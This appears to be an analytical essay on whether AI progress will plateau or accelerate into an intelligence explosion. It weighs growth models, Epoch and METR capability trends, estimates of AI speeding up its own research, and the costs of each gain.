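E depends mostly on the text, just as the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect depends on the events. Many sentences could continue in several reasonable ways, and no reader can know which one the writer chose. If E is 1.7, even a perfect predictor would be as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among e^1.7, or about 5.5, equally likely continuations.

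A model would need more ability than the writers had to reach that floor. For example, a medical report might describe a patient's symptoms and give the diagnosis, confirmed by autopsy, in its last line. The author knew the diagnosis before writing, but a model reading from the beginning has to work it out. It can give the right disease the highest probability the symptoms justify only if it diagnoses as well as anyone possibly could. A model at the floor for all medical writing would therefore diagnose better than any living doctor.

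The error is also a poor guide to when such abilities arrive. Suppose that one word in a thousand is as hard as that diagnosis, and the model raises the probability it gives to the right word from 1 to 90 per cent. Its average error falls by

ln(90) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0045,

which is less than a tenth of the smallest gain in the table. A model could improve by as much just by getting better at guessing where the commas go.

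The floor doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where developers can reward a model for a proof that passes a check or a program that runs, even if nobody has written it before.

### Why an early curve hides its plateau

Levels of capability have the same problem as the floor. The simplest curve with a ceiling was dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is capability and K is the ceiling. Dividing by A gives the growth rate,

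k(1 − A/K).

When capability is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by 1 per cent. The fall is 10 per cent at 10 per cent of the ceiling, and 50 per cent at half the ceiling.

Suppose that capability follows a logistic curve and would double every four months if nothing held it back. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time would be about four and a half months. Nobody would notice the slowdown, because published estimates for AI differ by more than that even for much the same period. Yet capability would reach half of the ceiling less than 13 months later. Fitting a curve to the data can also give a badly wrong ceiling, as it did in Modis's forecast for internet use.

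*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins by observing that all exponential growth runs into limits. Its author recognises that what matters is when the curve will flatten, since a limit that applies only after AI has used up the universe comes "a bit too late for us". The essay argues that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who has memorised everything humans know.

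The main reason it gives is a shortage of data. If models already learn from a tenth of all books and web pages, as the author supposes, then using the rest would be a single tenfold increase, which would help little. After that, an AI system would have to discover new things through experiments, which are slow. But this shortage affects a method that needs enormous amounts of text. One commenter points out, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that people learn from far less data, and expects the S-curve to level off far above human ability. The author admits that the argument about algorithms is the weakest part. The claim that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth is correct, but it doesn't establish how high the plateau would be.

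*Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, on the same forum, gives extremely rapid growth a probability of about 60 per cent because it follows "if trends continue at anything like current rates". It may well follow, but the early part of a curve can't establish that the trends will continue. The argument therefore needs other support for its premise, as the essay on limits does for its claim of a plateau.

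### What growth rates can and cannot establish

Economists often describe self-improvement with a more flexible equation,

dA/dt = kA^r,

in which r measures the returns. If capability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^r. Ord works through the cases, and the differences are easy to see if we set k to 1 and start with a capability of 1.

| r | Kind of growth | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 2 years |
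|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a straight line | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1 | exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | infinite since year 1 |

If r were the same at every level of capability, a researcher could measure it now and know whether an explosion was coming, because in this model capability becomes infinite at a definite date whenever r is above 1. Several recent studies of AI research try to estimate something like r.

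Ord's objection is that nothing guarantees that r stays the same. In general the speed of improvement is some function f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small gain,

∫ dA ÷ f(A), taken from today's capability upwards.

Whether that sum is finite depends on f at levels nobody has reached. Suppose researchers measure r = 1.1 while capability climbs from 1 to 100, which takes 3.7 years. If r stays at 1.1, capability becomes infinite 6.3 years later. If r drops to 0.9 above 100, it never becomes infinite. If improvement stops altogether at 200, the ceiling is only one doubling above the last measurement, even though the measurements seemed to show an explosion. Returns can also be modest at first and improve later.

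Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also consider how the returns are changing and how short each improvement cycle could become.

The choice of formula can determine the answer before anyone has measured anything. A post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, considers a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so that its intelligence grows like T·log(T), barely faster than a straight line. The post's author finds it plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but says that we can't know. Ord considers a case of much faster growth, dA/dt = A·log(A), in which capability A grows as an exponential of an exponential. This is faster than any ordinary exponential, but capability stays finite at every date.

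An explosion to infinity also needs the cycles of improvement to get shorter and shorter. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined that AI systems would take over the work of doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling took two years, the faster systems would need one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Walsh's ceiling comes from the same halving series, applied to gains instead of times. If the cycles shrank only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, like Yampolskiy's series, the total time would have no limit and the explosion would never reach infinity.

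Growth can still be alarming even if capability never becomes infinite. In Ord's example, a system improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, on his formula the system would be more than a thousand times more capable within a year.

### What the Epoch and METR trends show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The best score rose slightly faster than that between August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

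Across models, the score has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, over many orders of magnitude. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have made each operation roughly three times as effective each year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, which should add 16 to 18 points to the score annually.

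The actual rise is a little below that. The gap could be the beginning of a plateau, or algorithms could be improving slightly more slowly than people think. Public information about the training compute of models released since 2024 is too poor to tell which.

Whether the trend is a straight line also depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues' model defines capability as the exponential of the index, so a rise of 15 points multiplies capability by more than three million. We can't tell from either scale how many points separate GPT-6 Astra from the danger threshold.

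METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and then finds the length of task that a model completes half of the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest up to then. In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were closer to four months.

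Since then, models have become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May, METR's chart showed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but the longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The most recent measurements can't show whether the trend has changed, because a model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 200-hour horizon would both finish nearly all the tasks.

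The horizon also depends on the success rate required. At 80 per cent, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If a model had the same risk of failing in every minute of work, its 50 per cent horizon would be about three times its 80 per cent horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times. Someone who needs reliable work therefore benefits much less from the headline trend than someone who can retry failed tasks.

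Ord's point about the average time between failures also applies to time horizons, which become infinite once a model stops making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. Such a model might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea, and another model might solve much harder problems with less computation.

### How strong is the feedback so far?

A plateau might also arrive because AI systems fail to speed up the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or computing. In their model three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

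- the improvement in algorithms that comes from each unit of growth in research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled every year;
- the growth in research effort that comes from each extra point on the Epoch index;
- the 6.5 points that come from each unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency.

The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. If it doesn't, the next point will take longer than the last unless somebody supplies more researchers or chips.

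They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

So the feedback was a little more than half as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were 1.5-fold, each point would add only 2.6 per cent, and the feedback would be about six times too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam similarly estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

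Both calculations average over a period in which how people use AI changed completely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote their own code until 2023, took short snippets from chatbots until 2025, and now have agents that can write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns are rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them list reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data, computing or experiments. They find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

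Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, and METR published its report on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

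Anthropic's own estimates had been below a doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives them as at least 1.5 times in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz writes that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump. This weakens Naam's argument, made before the report came out, that there was no sign of acceleration.

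Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's serious caveats. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders have to rely on METR's account for much of this.

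Progress can also double its pace once without self-sustaining feedback, in which case the line on the graph gets steeper but stays straight. Anthropic employees told METR in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15 per cent a point, research effort doubles in five points, so if the two models were less than five points apart, the feedback implied by the polls would be above the threshold. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and the company as a whole speeds up less than its individual employees do.

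None of this evidence shows where the ceiling is. If feedback is too weak to sustain itself, ordinary research still continues, and strong feedback would only mean reaching the ceiling sooner. The search for obstacles in METR's report is more relevant. Its researchers found no sign of any in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about this several times and have no confidence in the conclusion.

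### What each gain costs

A ceiling should show up in the compute needed for each improvement, which becomes enormous near a limit. On the Epoch index, each extra point takes about 17 per cent more effective compute than the one before. The usual scaling law implies a steady percentage increase like this however far away the ceiling is, whereas approaching a limit would make the percentage itself rise.

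According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of rising spending at OpenAI, where the median researcher's use of coding agents went from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, which would come to $150,000 over a working year. The increase could mean that progress is getting harder or that the agents have become worth paying for, and the chart doesn't show which.

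METR has measured one small part of AI research more precisely. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and in 82 steps they made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR also gave six AI models the already optimised program and budgets of up to $10,000, which would buy a speed-up of about 4 per cent at the human rate, but the models made only small contributions.

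Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches brings in a lot of fruit at first, then has nothing to do until someone builds a taller one. An observer who saw only the harvest might mistakenly think the tree was bare.

Some parts of the work have low ceilings. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a program already uses half of what a chip can deliver, so nobody can make that part more than twice as fast. Other parts have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the remaining parts limit the overall pace.

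The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to outdoing the best humans within a few years, because a computer can check the answers. A developer can quickly see whether a small model trains faster, but AI research stops resembling mathematics at the largest scale, where finding out whether an idea works requires a very expensive training run.

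### Telling a ceiling from a shortage

If AI progress slows in the next few years, the cause may be a lack of money, though many people will say that it has hit the ceiling. Suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion and this cost triples every year. It would exceed the world's yearly output in about 11 years, so spending has to stop growing at that rate well before then. Electricity and public consent may run short sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

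Data may also run short, though researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some argue that better algorithms mostly get more out of the same data, while others argue that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from improvements in the data.

In principle, we can tell a shortage from a ceiling by comparing the gain per year with the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Situation | Points a year | Points per tenfold increase |
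|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 14 to 15 | about 15 |
| Training compute stops growing, algorithms go on tripling in efficiency | about 7 | about 15 |
| Both keep growing, but a ceiling is near | about 7 | about 6 |

In the second row, progress has halved, but another tenfold increase would still bring as much improvement as before if someone could pay for it. In the third row, the money is available but buys less improvement.

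Researchers can't observe effective compute directly. They usually estimate the contribution of algorithms by taking the rise in capability and subtracting the part that extra computing explains. If capability stalled at a ceiling, researchers using this method would conclude that algorithms had stopped improving, and the third row would look like a shortage of good ideas. To avoid this circular reasoning, someone would have to run one fixed training method at many scales, as Jones did with Hex, and use tests that the best models still often fail. AI companies could do this, and much of the data they would need to publish is on the wish list of Cunningham and colleagues.

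With results like those, several observations would be evidence for a ceiling close to present systems. The gain from each tenfold increase would shrink faster than the scaling law predicts, over at least two or three such increases, while data and computing stayed plentiful. Models built by different companies in different ways would stop improving at the same level of performance. Giving models more time to think or switching to a new method would stop helping. The evidence would be strongest if all this happened in skills that confer power, on tests where much higher scores were possible.

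Steady gains over the next two or three tenfold increases in effective compute would be evidence against a nearby ceiling, especially if they continued after models had passed the best human teams. A new method that resumed progress from the level where an old one had stalled would also be evidence against it, because this would show that the old method had caused the plateau. Effective compute currently grows about tenfold each year, so both kinds of evidence should start to appear before the end of the decade.
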